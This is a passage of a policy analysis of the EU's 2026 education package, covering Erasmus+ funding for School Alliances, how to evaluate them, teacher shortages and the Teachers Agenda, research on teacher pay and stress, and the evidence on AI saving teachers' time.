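The 2027 Erasmus+ call has a budget of over €5.3 billion and is the first to fund the package's priorities, according to the European Commission's *Over €5.3 billion for wider opportunities under Erasmus+ 2027 call* (2026). The 2026 call had €5.2 billion. Most of the money goes to other activities, including student exchanges, vocational training, youth work and sport. In its announcement, the Commission gave no separate amount for the school partnerships, although it did give one for Centres of Vocational Excellence, which can receive up to €4 million each.

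The law behind the current Erasmus+ programme reserves 83% of the main budget for education and training, and at least 15.2% of that for schools. Applied to €5.3 billion, these shares give a rough estimate of €670 million for all school exchanges and projects. The EU has around 60 million primary and secondary pupils, so this would be about €11 per pupil, compared with the thousands of euros per pupil that governments spend each year.

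Erasmus+ can therefore pay for the extra work of cooperating across borders, but not for the main costs of better teaching. If an Alliance concludes that weak readers need an extra lesson every day, national or local authorities will have to pay the teachers.

### The budget after 2027

The EU has not yet agreed the Erasmus+ programme for 2028–2034, which would have to pay for the 100 Alliances a year. The Commission proposed €40.8 billion. On 29 September 2026 the European Parliament's culture and education committee voted for €47.39 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers push for €47bn Erasmus+ overhaul, championing mobility* (2026). The committee's rapporteur, who leads Parliament's work on the text, had to deal with more than 1,200 amendments, according to EUF's *An Important Milestone Towards the Next Erasmus Programme* (2026).

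The full Parliament adopted its position on Erasmus+ for talks with the member states in October, by 454 votes to 34 with 93 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for €47b budget for Erasmus+ learning mobility* (2026). Parliament wants to reserve 74.6% of the programme's budget for education and training. That would be about €35 billion over seven years under Parliament's proposed budget, or about €30 billion under the Commission's.

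The Council normally leaves the funding amount out of its position on a single programme. Governments settle the amounts when they negotiate the whole long-term budget, which they must adopt unanimously and with Parliament's consent. Erasmus+ will compete for money with farming, defence and regional aid, and countries that pay more into the budget than they receive usually want a smaller total. The amount Parliament voted for is therefore a starting point for negotiation, and the Commission's figure could also be cut.

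Both proposals look larger than they are because Erasmus+ spending has already grown during the current budget. The Commission's €40.8 billion averages €5.8 billion a year, against €5.3 billion in 2027. The figures are in current prices, so they include future inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year, the programme would need about €5.7 billion a year to keep its 2027 purchasing power. On this estimate, spending would barely grow in real terms under the Commission's proposal and would grow by about 18% under Parliament's, which averages €6.8 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the annual calls also include money from other EU funds and from countries outside the EU.

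The size of the grant determines whether that budget can cover 100 Alliances a year. At €500,000 each, they would cost €50 million a year, less than 1% of the average annual budget the Commission proposes. At the €4 million a vocational centre can receive, they would cost €400 million, or 7%. Grants as large as a European University's would take up a quarter of the budget. So the Commission will have to make the grants much smaller than those for university alliances, or cut something else.

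### How many schools 100 Alliances would reach

If schools have 300 pupils on average, the EU's 60 million pupils attend about 200,000 schools. The true number could be much higher or lower, but this estimate is close enough to judge the plan's scale. The table assumes that 100 new Alliances start every year from 2028 to 2034 and that no school joins twice.

| Schools per Alliance | Schools joining each year | Share of EU schools | Total after seven years | Share of EU schools |
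|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.25% | 3,500 | 1.75% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 7,000 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1.5% | 21,000 | 10.5% |

These assumptions are generous. The Commission's wording, "scale-up to 100 Alliances yearly", suggests that the number would rise gradually. It could also mean that Erasmus+ would support 100 Alliances at any one time, which would make the total far smaller.

Even a very successful Alliance programme would barely change the EU average. If 3.5% of schools took part and each cut its share of underachievers by ten percentage points, the EU share would fall by 0.35 points. The gap between the 2025 mathematics result and the EU target is almost 19 points.

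The effect could be larger if school authorities copied what worked. An authority with 200 schools might test a method in four of them and then introduce it in the rest. That is the best argument for putting authorities in charge. The most useful product of an Alliance would therefore be reliable knowledge about whether a method works, because an authority that copied a method after one year of good results that were due to chance could waste the time of all 200 schools.

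### Telling an Alliance's effect from chance

Suppose an Alliance tests one year group in its ten schools, with 60 pupils in each, and the average mathematics score rises by ten points on the PISA scale in three years. Part of the rise could come from a new national curriculum, a recovery from the pandemic or a change in the schools' intake. The schools may also have joined after an unusually bad year, in which case their scores would probably have improved anyway.

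A ten-point rise could also be due to chance. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so the average for a year group of 600 typically varies by about four points (100 divided by the square root of 600) because the pupils are different. The change between two year groups has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

Comparing the Alliance with ten similar schools outside it would help to rule out national trends, but random variation in those schools would widen the margin of error to about 16 points. A single Alliance of this size therefore couldn't reliably show a worthwhile gain of 5 or 10 points. If 100 Alliances used the same test and evaluators compared their 1,000 schools with 1,000 others, the margin from differences between pupils would shrink to less than two points. The Commission should evaluate the programme as a whole, which requires choosing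 a common test before the first Alliances start.

The comparison schools also need to be as keen to improve. Schools that apply for a European grant tend to have energetic heads and staff with time to spare, so their results might rise faster than average even without an Alliance. A lottery among good applications would solve this if the losing schools took the same tests and joined a later round. If the Commission does not want a lottery, evaluators could use the experts' ranking to compare schools just above the funding line with those just below it, much as Clark did with close votes in England.

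London's schools show how easily a network can get credit for a wider improvement. From 2003 the British government's London Challenge paired weak secondary schools with successful ones and gave them experienced advisers. London's results rose from below the English average to above it, and other cities copied the programme. But Greaves, Macmillan and Sibieta (2014), in *Lessons from London Schools for Attainment Gaps and Social Mobility*, found that much of the improvement among poor teenagers came from better results in primary school. The London Challenge did not extend to primary schools until 2008, so although it may have helped, it cannot have caused most of the rise.

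Erasmus+ has funded experiments before. In its MENTEP project, researchers randomly assigned nearly 500 schools in 11 countries to test an online tool for teachers to assess their own digital skills. The trial measured effects on teachers rather than pupils, but it shows that education ministries can agree on a common design. EACEA's *European policy experimentations* (2025), a call for projects testing education policies in several countries, includes a topic on basic skills in schools. The Commission could test the Alliances in the same way.

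### Evidence on school networks

Studies of school networks give mixed results, and much of the best evidence comes from England. *Does School-to-School Collaboration Promote School Improvement?* (Chapman and Muijs, 2014) matched schools in federations, which share leadership or a governing body, with similar schools outside any federation. The federated schools had better results, especially where a strong school had joined a weak one to raise its standards. The gains took two to four years to appear. Because the schools were not assigned at random, the federations may have attracted better leaders from the start.

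Looser networks have done less well. *Research Learning Communities* (Rose et al., 2017) reported a trial with 119 primary schools. Two teachers from each school in the programme attended workshops with colleagues from other schools, discussed research and then tried out ideas with their own staff. Pupils' reading at the end of primary school was no better than in the control schools. *Challenge the Gap* (West et al., 2017) evaluated a two-year programme in which schools with a good record of teaching poor pupils worked with groups of other schools. Schools in the programme made no overall gain in attainment compared with similar schools.

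A trial in the US state of Tennessee suggests that such networks may lack advice on a teacher's specific weaknesses from a colleague who is in the same school every day. *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay et al., 2020) describes how school heads paired teachers who had a specific weakness, such as questioning pupils, with a colleague at their school who was good at it. The pairs watched each other teach and discussed how to improve. Pupils of the weaker teachers scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than pupils in the control group.

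This would be hard to copy in an Alliance. Its teachers may meet in person only a few times a year, often in a language that is not their own, and they follow different curricula. Methods for teaching reading are particularly hard to transfer because Finnish spelling, for example, is almost perfectly regular, while French spelling is not. Methods for teaching mathematics and science transfer more easily. An Alliance is most likely to work if it pairs schools according to their specific strengths and weaknesses, keeps the same teachers in contact between visits and concentrates on one subject.

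A weak school in Bratislava may not need a partner abroad, because it can probably find a good mathematics department nearby where the teachers use the same textbooks. Working with a foreign school makes most sense when the problem lies in the school system. For example, teachers from a country that separates pupils by ability at the age of ten can learn from one that keeps them together until 16. But only the authorities can act on that lesson, which is another reason they need to be closely involved.

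### What earlier school partnerships did for pupils

The EU has paid for school partnerships since the 1990s, first under Comenius and later under Erasmus+, but it knows little about their effect on test results. *Impact of the Comenius School Partnerships on the Participant Schools* (2007), a study for the Commission by researchers in Kassel and Halle, relied mainly on surveys of the participating schools. Teachers reported that pupils had become more interested in other countries and more willing to use foreign languages, and that teachers had gained new contacts and ideas. The study had no comparison group, and the people judging the projects had often run them.

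Satisfaction with earlier partnerships is not evidence that the new ones will raise reading or mathematics scores, because few of the earlier ones tried to. The reports of satisfaction still have some value, because a pupil who has prepared a presentation with a Polish class and then stayed with a Polish family has probably learned things that a mathematics test does not measure. Exchanges may well also improve citizenship, which is one of the EU's five basic skills.

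### The advisory network and its 30 regional services

Most schools will never join an Alliance. For them, the Commission plans an EU Network of Advisory and Support Services, which from 2027 will connect the national and regional bodies that already advise schools. Ireland's national service, Oide, for instance, trains teachers and school leaders and sends advisers to schools. The network would let such bodies exchange materials and methods, and countries with weak services could learn from those with better ones.

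According to EUbusiness, the network will help with leadership, well-being, digital and AI readiness, and cooperation with parents. The list does not include teaching reading, mathematics or science. The network may improve that teaching indirectly, because well-led schools with calm pupils are more likely to teach well, but it addresses the main problem behind the package less directly than the Alliances do.

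Erasmus+ will also support 30 new regional services. The Commission has not announced where they will be, how many advisers each will have or how long the grants will last. The EU has about 240 regions in its standard statistical classification, so only about one in eight could have a service of its own. If the 30 services covered the whole EU, each would serve more than 6,000 schools. An adviser who visited two schools a day over a 180-day school year could see 360 of them once, so the services will have to choose between working closely with a few schools and giving general guidance to many.

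Research on coaching supports working closely with teachers. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) combined 60 studies of programmes in which an expert repeatedly observes a teacher and gives individual feedback. On average, coaching raised pupils' achievement by 0.18 standard deviations, about half the average effect of tutoring. Programmes with more than 100 teachers had smaller effects, perhaps because it is hard to find many good coaches. A regional service with ten advisers might follow the same 50 schools for several years, starting with those that have the most underachievers. That will depend on the regional budget, because the advisers will still need salaries after the Erasmus+ grants end.

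## Teacher shortages and the EU Teachers Agenda

Tutoring, School Alliances and advisory services all depend on experienced teachers, and many schools struggle to staff even their regular classes. In its November text on skills and jobs, the European Commission listed teachers among the occupations with widespread shortages across the EU in 2025, along with IT specialists and civil engineers. The EU Teachers Agenda contains the Commission's advice to governments on attracting and retaining teachers.

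### How to measure a shortage

Schools have a teacher shortage when they cannot hire as many suitable teachers as they need on the pay and conditions they offer. Countries disagree about who is suitable. *Investing in Education 2026*, a Commission report on education spending and the teaching profession, describes several ways of measuring shortages (Montanari and Gambi, 2026). Some countries count posts vacant at the start of the school year, or teachers who leave. Others include posts held by teachers without the national qualification, or rely on surveys of head teachers.

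Suppose a school has 40 teaching posts. One is vacant, people without a teaching qualification fill two, and in three more a qualified teacher covers a subject outside their training, such as a biologist teaching physics. The school is short of one teacher if the ministry counts only vacancies, three if it adds unqualified staff, and six if it also adds teachers working outside their subject. A ministry can remove the vacancy from the statistics by enlarging classes or hiring another unqualified person.

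Surveys of head teachers pick up problems that vacancy figures miss, but the answers depend on what each head is used to. A head who once had ten applicants for every post may report a shortage when there are two. ETUCE's figure that 28.8% of pupils are in schools without a shortage relies on such reports, so it shows how common reported shortages are but not how many teachers are missing.

National totals also hide gaps between subjects and regions. A country can have too many primary teachers in its capital and no mathematics teachers in its villages. In most occupations, employers would raise pay where staff are scarce, or workers would move there. Montanari and Gambi note that the teacher labour market lacks much of this flexibility, so a local shortage can last for years.

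There is no single forecast of how many teachers the EU will need. Such a forecast would require assumptions about retirement ages, numbers in training, resignations and class sizes in 27 countries. National models are more practical. Ireland's model uses expected pupil numbers to estimate how many teachers will be needed, then compares this with the expected number of new teachers, resignations, retirements and career breaks, separately for primary and secondary schools. Italy and Austria have built forecasts with the Commission's help.

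### Why schools run short

The most predictable cause of the shortages is age. The EU has more than 5 million teachers, and 40% are 50 or older, so about 2 million will reach 65 within 15 years, an average of more than 130,000 a year. Schools may not have to replace them all, because the number of children in pre-primary and primary education fell by 4% between 2019 and 2024. But the number of secondary pupils rose by 4% over the same period, and pre-primary teachers cannot simply move to teaching secondary subjects such as physics.

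Young people have also become less interested in teaching. The share of 15-year-old girls who expect to become teachers has fallen from 12% to 7.3% over the past two decades, and interest among boys has not risen enough to offset the decline.

Much of the information on current teachers comes from the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which covers teachers and head teachers. The 2024 round covered lower secondary schools in 23 member states. Germany, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg did not take part at that level, so EU averages leave out the EU's largest country. Across the countries that took part in both the 2018 and 2024 rounds, the share of teachers with less than five years' experience who said teaching had been their first choice of career fell from 54.3% to 52.4%. The differences between countries are much larger than this change. The table combines the survey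 results with data on official pay scales, all from Montanari and Gambi.

| | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| New teachers for whom teaching was the first choice of career | Hungary 66.5%, Portugal 65.9% | Latvia 25.6%, Estonia 34.7% |
| Change in that share since 2018 | Sweden +13.2 points, Austria +8.9 | Lithuania −29.2 points, Latvia −26.4 |
| Teachers who would choose the job again | Italy 87.5% | Latvia 62.3% |
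| Pay rise from the bottom to the top of the scale | Cyprus 149% | Denmark 16% |
| Years needed to reach the top of the scale | Slovakia 40, Spain 39 | Denmark and the Netherlands 12 |

Estonia has the EU's best science results but almost the lowest share of new teachers for whom teaching was their first-choice career. One explanation is that people who come to teaching later can be very good at it. Another is that Estonia still relies on an older generation of teachers. Its teachers over 50 are far more likely than those under 30 to have had teaching as their first choice. If the second explanation is right, Estonia's results could suffer when that generation retires.

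Many new teachers leave early. In England, which tracks each year's new teachers, about a third have left state schools within five years. TALIS cannot measure this directly because it surveys only current teachers. Among those, the newest are the most willing to choose the job again, so regret about becoming a teacher is probably not the main reason for early departures. A temporary contract or a very difficult first class may matter more.

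**Workload** is a problem for both new and experienced teachers. In the 2018 round of TALIS, lower secondary teachers in OECD countries reported working about 39 hours a week on average, with just over 20 of those spent teaching. They spend much of the rest on preparation and marking, which good lessons require, so a government that wants to save teachers time should start by cutting forms, reports and meetings.

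In October, ETUCE (2026) cited new findings from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. Almost half of lower secondary teachers in Europe experience stress at work, and 24% say the job harms their mental health. Nearly 80% of educational establishments name difficult pupils and parents as a major risk to staff well-being. The union added that teachers increasingly have to deal with pupils' social and emotional problems, often without help from specialist staff.

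### What the Commission asks of governments in the Agenda

According to Montanari and Gambi, the Council's March 2026 Recommendation on human capital had already called for teaching to be made more attractive, among many other requests on education and jobs. The Teachers Agenda is devoted to the subject. EUbusiness reported that the Commission wants governments to tackle shortages through better careers and working conditions, stronger initial education and professional development, and more control for teachers over the use of AI. It also wants governments to include teachers' representatives in EU discussions.

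#### Careers and working conditions

In many countries, a teacher who wants promotion has to leave the classroom to become a deputy or head. A ministry can instead create senior teaching posts, such as mentor or head of mathematics, with extra pay and fewer lessons. Montanari and Gambi acknowledge that direct evidence that such posts attract or keep teachers is limited, but they cite research in which student teachers considered career prospects, salary and workload at least as important as the chance to work with children. The strongest students particularly valued opportunities to advance.

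Smaller classes, a popular remedy for workload, would make a shortage worse because cutting classes from 25 pupils to 20 takes a quarter more teachers for the same timetable. Montanari and Gambi also note that general cuts in class size do little for learning relative to their cost. Hiring school secretaries, assistants and counsellors is a better way to reduce workload in a country short of teachers, because most of them come from other professions.

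#### Initial education and professional development

Stronger initial education could mean longer courses, stricter selection or more time in classrooms. The first two would probably reduce the number of new teachers for some years. Any improvement in teaching may also be small if governments judge quality by certificates. *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared teachers in New York City who entered the profession by different routes. Pupils of certified and uncertified teachers made similar progress on average, but teachers within each group differed widely in effectiveness. More supervised practice seems a safer reform than another year of lectures, although a study of one American city is limited evidence for Europe.

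The evidence for professional development is stronger. In a meta-analysis by Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, for example, coaching teachers raised pupils' results. The main difficulty is often finding time for it. In a school with two vacancies, a teacher who attends a day's course may leave a class without a lesson. Governments that follow this part of the Agenda will have to pay for cover as well as trainers.

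#### Teachers' say over AI

The Commission wants teachers to have "agency" in using AI, meaning that they decide whether and how a tool fits their lessons. Governments are unlikely to object. All delegations agreed to the Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on teachers in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), and ministers approved them on 11 May. The conclusions call for AI to support teachers' freedom to choose their methods and not replace it, according to EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers*.

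Disputes are more likely within schools. If a city buys a marking system and a teacher thinks its marks are unfair, national rules and employment contracts will determine whether the teacher may refuse to use it, since a non-binding text cannot settle the question.

#### Unions in the High-Level Group

The High-Level Group on Education and Training brings together senior officials from national education ministries and the Commission to discuss priorities for European cooperation. It does not adopt laws or set budgets. The Commission encourages governments to invite the European social partners in education, as well as teachers' representatives.

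This would give unions a chance to influence ideas before ministers start negotiating a text. It would also address a common complaint, since only 18% of European teachers feel they can influence the policies that affect their work, according to the evidence ETUCE presented in October. But an invitation is weaker than a permanent seat, because governments could hold the important discussions without the unions or invite individual teachers who speak only for themselves.

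### Teacher Academies 2.0

The EU's own practical contribution is a new version of the Erasmus+ Teacher Academies, partnerships in which universities, training colleges and schools from several countries develop courses for teachers and arrange exchanges. The Commission planned 25 academies by 2025 and had chosen 27 after two rounds of applications, 11 in the first and 16 in the second. Each could receive up to €1.5 million over three years, so the 27 academies cost at most about €40 million, or less than €8 per teacher in the EU.

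The first academies met their target for numbers and produced joint courses, study visits and online communities on subjects such as digital teaching and sustainability. It is unclear whether they improved anyone's teaching or kept anyone in the job, because there appears to be no published study that compares their participants with similar teachers elsewhere. In the second version, the Commission should record who takes part and check after three years which of them still teach.

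According to Xinhua, the academies will concentrate on novice teachers and school leaders from 2027. This is sensible because many teachers leave in their first few years and a head teacher affects the working life of everyone in the school. However, the evidence suggests that expectations should be modest. *Impacts of Comprehensive Teacher Induction* (Glazerman et al., 2010) reported a trial in 17 American school districts in which some primary schools received trained full-time mentors for their new teachers. The programme did not keep more of them in teaching. Where it lasted two years, pupils' results were better in the third year, by 0.20 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.11 in reading.

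Jacob and colleagues (2015) tested a training programme for school heads in rural Michigan. Pupils' results did not improve, but fewer teachers and heads left the schools that took part. Two trials with opposite results on retention are not enough to show whether the new academies will reduce shortages. A cross-border academy also cannot provide a mentor who visits every week, but it could train mentors and leave the visits to each country, provided that schools release experienced teachers for the work.

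### Pay, stress and status

*Investing in Education 2026* is the best available test of the Agenda's priorities because Montanari and Gambi examined why teachers do not regret choosing their career. Their main measure was a TALIS question that asked teachers whether they would choose the job again. In 2024, 76.5% of teachers in the EU said they would, down from 79.2% in 2018.

A logistic regression for 22 EU countries together estimated how the chance of teachers saying they would choose teaching again changed with each factor when the others stayed the same. Teachers who were satisfied with their salary were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would. Women were 12 points more likely than men to say so, and teachers with over 20 years' experience were 12 points less likely than those with up to five.

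The results for stress and status are easy to misread next to the one for pay. Salary satisfaction is recorded as yes or no, while stress and status are measured on scales on which teachers differ by several points. The reported figures for stress and status show the difference for a single point. TALIS scales of this kind have a standard deviation of two points, so doubling those figures gives a rough comparison with pay based on ordinary differences between teachers.

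| Factor | Difference reported, in percentage points | Rough difference for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with salary | +7 (yes compared with no) | – |
| Workplace stress | −5 per scale point | −10 |
| Feeling valued and able to influence policy | +3 to 4 per scale point | +6 to 8 |
| Satisfaction with the school as a workplace | +3 to 4 per scale point | +6 to 8 |
| Working with colleagues on lessons | +1 per scale point | +2 |

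On this comparison, stress matters at least as much as satisfaction with pay, and feeling valued about as much. Montanari and Gambi also found that salary satisfaction made no significant difference among teachers who disliked their school or felt that society did not value them. Pay cannot fully offset stress either, because highly stressed teachers were less likely to choose the job again even when satisfied with their salary.

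These are still correlations between answers on one questionnaire. A teacher in a good mood may rate everything better, and one who regrets the career may find the same timetable more stressful. The survey leaves out teachers who have already resigned, which probably makes the job look more attractive than it is. The analysis also uses satisfaction with pay, not pay itself, so it cannot show what would happen if a government raised salaries.

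#### What happens when pay rises

Studies of actual pay changes offer firmer evidence. *Does It Pay to Pay Teachers More?* (Hendricks, 2014), which Montanari and Gambi cite, found in Texas records that higher salaries reduced teacher turnover. The effect was largest for new teachers and disappeared at about 19 years' experience. *The Effect of Financial Incentives on the Retention of Shortage-Subject Teachers* (Sims and Benhenda, 2022) examined extra payments to early-career mathematics and physics teachers in parts of England. The payments were worth about 8% of salary, and teachers were 23% less likely to leave state schools in years when they were eligible.

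Higher pay can also attract better applicants, but this takes longer. In *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (2020), Nagler, Piopiunik and West studied Florida teachers who had started during recessions, when other graduate jobs were scarce. These teachers' pupils gained about 0.1 standard deviations more in mathematics than other teachers' pupils, probably because the recessions had made teaching more attractive compared with the alternatives. Higher salaries should have a similar effect.

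Raising the pay of everyone already in the job does much less for pupils. *Double for Nothing?* (de Ree et al., 2018) describes a large randomised trial in Indonesia, where the government doubled the base pay of certified teachers. The teachers became more satisfied with their income and fewer took second jobs, but their pupils learned no more over the next two or three years. The trial did not test whether double pay would eventually bring better people into teaching. Still, together these studies support spending first on new teachers and subjects with shortages. Such a policy may be hard to agree on, because many unions prefer common pay scales and history teachers may resent earning less than physics teachers.

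Countries where teachers' pay rises slowly could start by giving increases earlier. A Slovak teacher needs 40 years to reach the top of the pay scale, and by then higher pay is unlikely to affect whether they stay. Larger increases in the first ten years and smaller ones later would raise pay in the years when many teachers leave, while keeping total career earnings the same.

### How much governments can afford

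Teachers in most EU countries earn less than other graduates. Official starting salaries in lower secondary schools average 58% of what similarly educated workers earn, and the highest salaries on the scale reach 89%. The 58% figure exaggerates the disadvantage because it compares beginners with workers aged 25 to 64. Teachers of all ages actually earn 85% of what full-time workers with higher education earn, which is a fairer comparison. None of these figures fully accounts for pensions, and a secure pension can partly make up for a lower salary.

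In Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain, Belgium and Ireland, however, teachers at the top of the pay scale earn more than the average for similarly educated workers. Italy's teachers are the most willing to choose the job again. Yet they need 35 years to reach the top of the scale, and Italy devotes a smaller share of public spending to education than any other member state. A government therefore cannot judge from teachers' job satisfaction alone whether it pays them enough.

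Public spending on education in the EU was 4.8% of GDP in 2024, or about €860 billion. It made up 9.7% of all public spending, down from 10% in 2019, with national shares ranging from 8% in Italy to 14.3% in Sweden. Staff account for 66% of public spending on pre-primary and primary education and 72% of that on secondary education. These shares put spending on school staff across the EU at roughly €430 billion a year, including support staff and employers' social contributions.

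| Measure | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|
| Raise all school staff pay by 10% | €43 billion |
| Raise it by 18%, enough to close a 15% pay gap | €75 billion |
| Return education to 10% of public spending | €27 billion |
| The whole Erasmus+ call for 2027, for comparison | €5.3 billion |

If governments returned education to its 2019 share of public spending and used all the extra money for school staff, pay could rise by about 6%. Closing the average pay gap would take three times as much, which shows why finance ministers hesitate. The true cost could differ considerably, because the calculation applies the gap for lower secondary teachers to all school staff.

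Inflation also accounts for much of the growth in spending on school staff. Staff costs in pre-primary and primary education rose by 51% between 2015 and 2024, but by 18% after inflation. In secondary education they rose by 37%, or 7% after inflation. Part of this real growth paid for more staff.

Falling pupil numbers may not free money for higher salaries. Montanari and Gambi found no significant relationship between changes in pupil numbers and staff costs over the past decade. A village school that loses four pupils still needs a teacher for the class. Savings come only when authorities merge classes or close schools. Defence also rose from 2.5% to 3% of public spending between 2019 and 2024, and the Commission expects governments' combined deficit to grow from 3.1% of GDP in 2025 to 3.6% in 2027.

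The Commission asked governments to spend more on education when it presented the package, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas propone invertir más en educación y aprovechar la IA* (2026). Mînzatu wanted education to be "at the heart of economic strategies and budget decisions" (Κωστάκη, *Μινζάτου*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). The EU's current seven-year budget and pandemic recovery fund together provide around €150 billion for education and skills. Spread over seven years, that is about 2.5% of government spending on education, and much of the EU money goes on buildings, equipment, exchanges and adult training.

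### What unions, employers and governments want

ETUCE got the legal form it wanted, a Council Recommendation. At an event in December 2025, its representative Ekaterina Efimenko said this would be the strongest instrument for national reform, according to SOLIDAR (2026), a European network of civil society organisations. She also called for competitive salaries and for teachers to take part in all decisions on curricula and teaching methods.

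In its reply to the Commission's call for evidence, ETUCE warned that recruitment campaigns would not be enough. It wanted manageable workloads, secure jobs, good professional development and regular negotiation at every level from the school to the EU. Studies of pay and working conditions support the warning, since campaigns can attract applicants but do not address the reasons they later leave. ETUCE also disagrees with the Commission about what pupils should learn. In its position on the Union of Skills, ETUCE (2025) argued that a broad education, including arts, history and philosophy, makes teaching more attractive and improves basic skills. A ministry that raises mathematics results by cutting those subjects could therefore lose some teachers' support.

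The most persistent demand has been for social dialogue, meaning structured talks between unions and employers, often with public authorities. At a Commission hearing before the package, ETUCE used the slogan "nothing about us without us". Its president, John MacGabhann, said that a transformative Agenda had to rest on "robust and sustained social dialogue with the profession". ETUCE also asked Mînzatu for permanent talks at European and national level and a larger role for teachers' organisations in EU-funded programmes. The place in the High-Level Group meets only a small part of these demands.

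Since the launch, the union has supported the Agenda's general direction and repeated its demands. Its European director, Jelmer Evers, spoke alongside Mînzatu at the European Parliament on 18 November. She called the Agenda a key pillar of the package, while he asked for investment in the profession and more teacher involvement in policymaking, according to ETUCE (2026). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, held a ministerial conference in Montenegro on 3 December, where ministers adopted a resolution on teachers. ETUCE (2026) welcomed the resolution and again called for sustained public investment, stronger social dialogue and protection of teachers' autonomy.

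CESI, a smaller European trade union confederation, has made similar complaints about low salaries and unsustainable workloads. It too wants the Agenda to lead to public investment. The unions unsurprisingly agree on this, since their members would benefit, but the evidence on pay and stress gives them a good case, especially for teachers early in their careers.

Education employers are often the public authorities that would have to pay for better conditions, but they have worked with the unions on workload. ETUCE and the European Federation of Education Employers (EFEE) published a joint report on well-being at work in 2025 and have since reached an agreement on the right to disconnect, which should protect teachers from having to answer messages at all hours. The agreement takes effect through national unions and employers, so its value to teachers depends on whether and how they implement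 it.

The Council has not yet adopted the Agenda, so governments have not responded collectively. They can easily support requests for attractive careers and a say over AI because they would still decide the details. A numerical commitment, such as a maximum share of working time for administration or a minimum starting salary relative to other graduates, would be more useful to teachers but much harder to negotiate.

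### Where the EU has influence over pay and stress

The Agenda could help those who negotiate teachers' salaries, although it cannot raise salaries itself. A union can show the finance minister that the country's starting pay is unusually low, and an education minister can use the same comparison in budget talks. ETUCE's *New European Commission report confirms* (2026) already uses the Commission's figures to argue for higher pay and better conditions together.

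The European Semester is another route, because it puts teachers' pay and numbers before the officials who oversee national budgets. ETUCE's *Future of Funding* (2026) describes a September meeting at which unions, education employers and the Commission's economic and education departments discussed education spending and how the social partners could have more influence on the 2027 Semester cycle.

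The EU has much more legal power over stress at work than over pay. Its law on health and safety at work already requires employers, including schools, to assess risks to their staff. On 2 September 2026 the European Parliament's employment committee called on the Commission to propose a dedicated law on psychosocial risks, such as excessive workload and harassment. The Commission does not have to agree. If it did, and the Parliament and Council adopted the law, school authorities would have to comply and pay for extra staff or lighter timetables from the same national and local budgets.

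## AI as an answer to teacher shortages

EUbusiness reported that the Commission, in its summary of the Teachers Agenda, listed "teachers' agency in the use of AI" among its answers to shortages. Teachers who can refuse a bad tool may well find the job more attractive, but this is a much weaker claim than saying AI can make up for missing teachers.

### What the Commission has claimed

Xinhua's report of the same announcement separated shortages from AI more clearly, presenting teachers' say over AI as its own point in the Agenda. The proposal's official title, as listed in the InfoEUROPA catalogue, does not mention AI. In July the Commission had also treated shortages and digital education as separate problems.

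Mînzatu's strongest remark about AI at the launch was that it could amplify "tutoring, personalized learning", as quoted in Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026), which carried an Agence France-Presse report. She was explaining why the EU can promote AI in schools while it tries to curb young teenagers' access to social media. She did not present AI tutoring as a remedy for teacher vacancies.

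The idea that AI could reduce teachers' workload comes from other EU texts. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a September review of research on generative AI in education, lists less paperwork for overworked teachers among the possible benefits. Education ministers also suggested in their May conclusions on teachers and AI that more efficient administration could free time for teaching and learning, according to the Council of the EU's *AI in education* (2026).

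AI could ease a shortage by saving teachers enough time that more of them stay, by tutoring pupils, or by keeping lessons going when a school has no qualified teacher. The package offers some support for the first two but none specific to the third.

### Time saved on planning, marking and paperwork

AI might reduce the time teachers spend on work outside lessons. In the 2018 round of TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers, lower secondary teachers spent about 6.5 hours a week planning lessons, four marking and almost three on administration. The package could help teachers use AI for these tasks through training, the advisory network and EDU-EDIC, the planned consortium for shared digital services. The Commission has not set a target for hours saved.

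The best trial of time savings, *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (Roy and colleagues, National Foundation for Educational Research, 2024), involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools in England. The researchers randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT with a short guide and asked the others to plan without generative AI. Over ten weeks, teachers recorded how long they spent preparing science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. The ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week and the other group 81, a saving of 25 minutes (31%). Experienced teachers who reviewed samples of the materials without knowing which group had made them saw no difference in quality.

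Surveys produce much larger figures. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked more than 2,000 American teachers about AI in 2025. About a third used it at least weekly, and they estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Google reported an average saving of ten hours a week in a pilot with 100 teachers in Northern Ireland, also based on the teachers' own estimates.

Part of the difference is that the English trial covered only one task for two year groups. The surveys also cover enthusiasts, who have the most reason to use AI and to think well of it. And people are poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them by 19%. AI models have improved a lot since both trials, so a teacher could probably save more than 25 minutes now. How much more is uncertain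 without a new trial that measures a teacher's whole working week.

Many teachers would save no time at first because they do not use AI. In *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025), the OECD found that 36% of lower secondary teachers in its member countries had used AI for work in the previous year, compared with 14% in France. About two-thirds of users had asked AI to summarise a topic or draft a lesson plan, but only about a quarter had used it for marking. Among teachers who had not used AI, about three-quarters said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. These figures are two years old and AI use has probably risen since, but they support the case for training.

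### Why saved hours are not extra teachers

Suppose a school has 40 teachers who each work 39 hours a week. If AI saved each teacher two hours a week, the school would save 80 hours, about the working time of two full-time teachers. Each teacher would save two hours if the 31% saving from the English trial applied to all planning.

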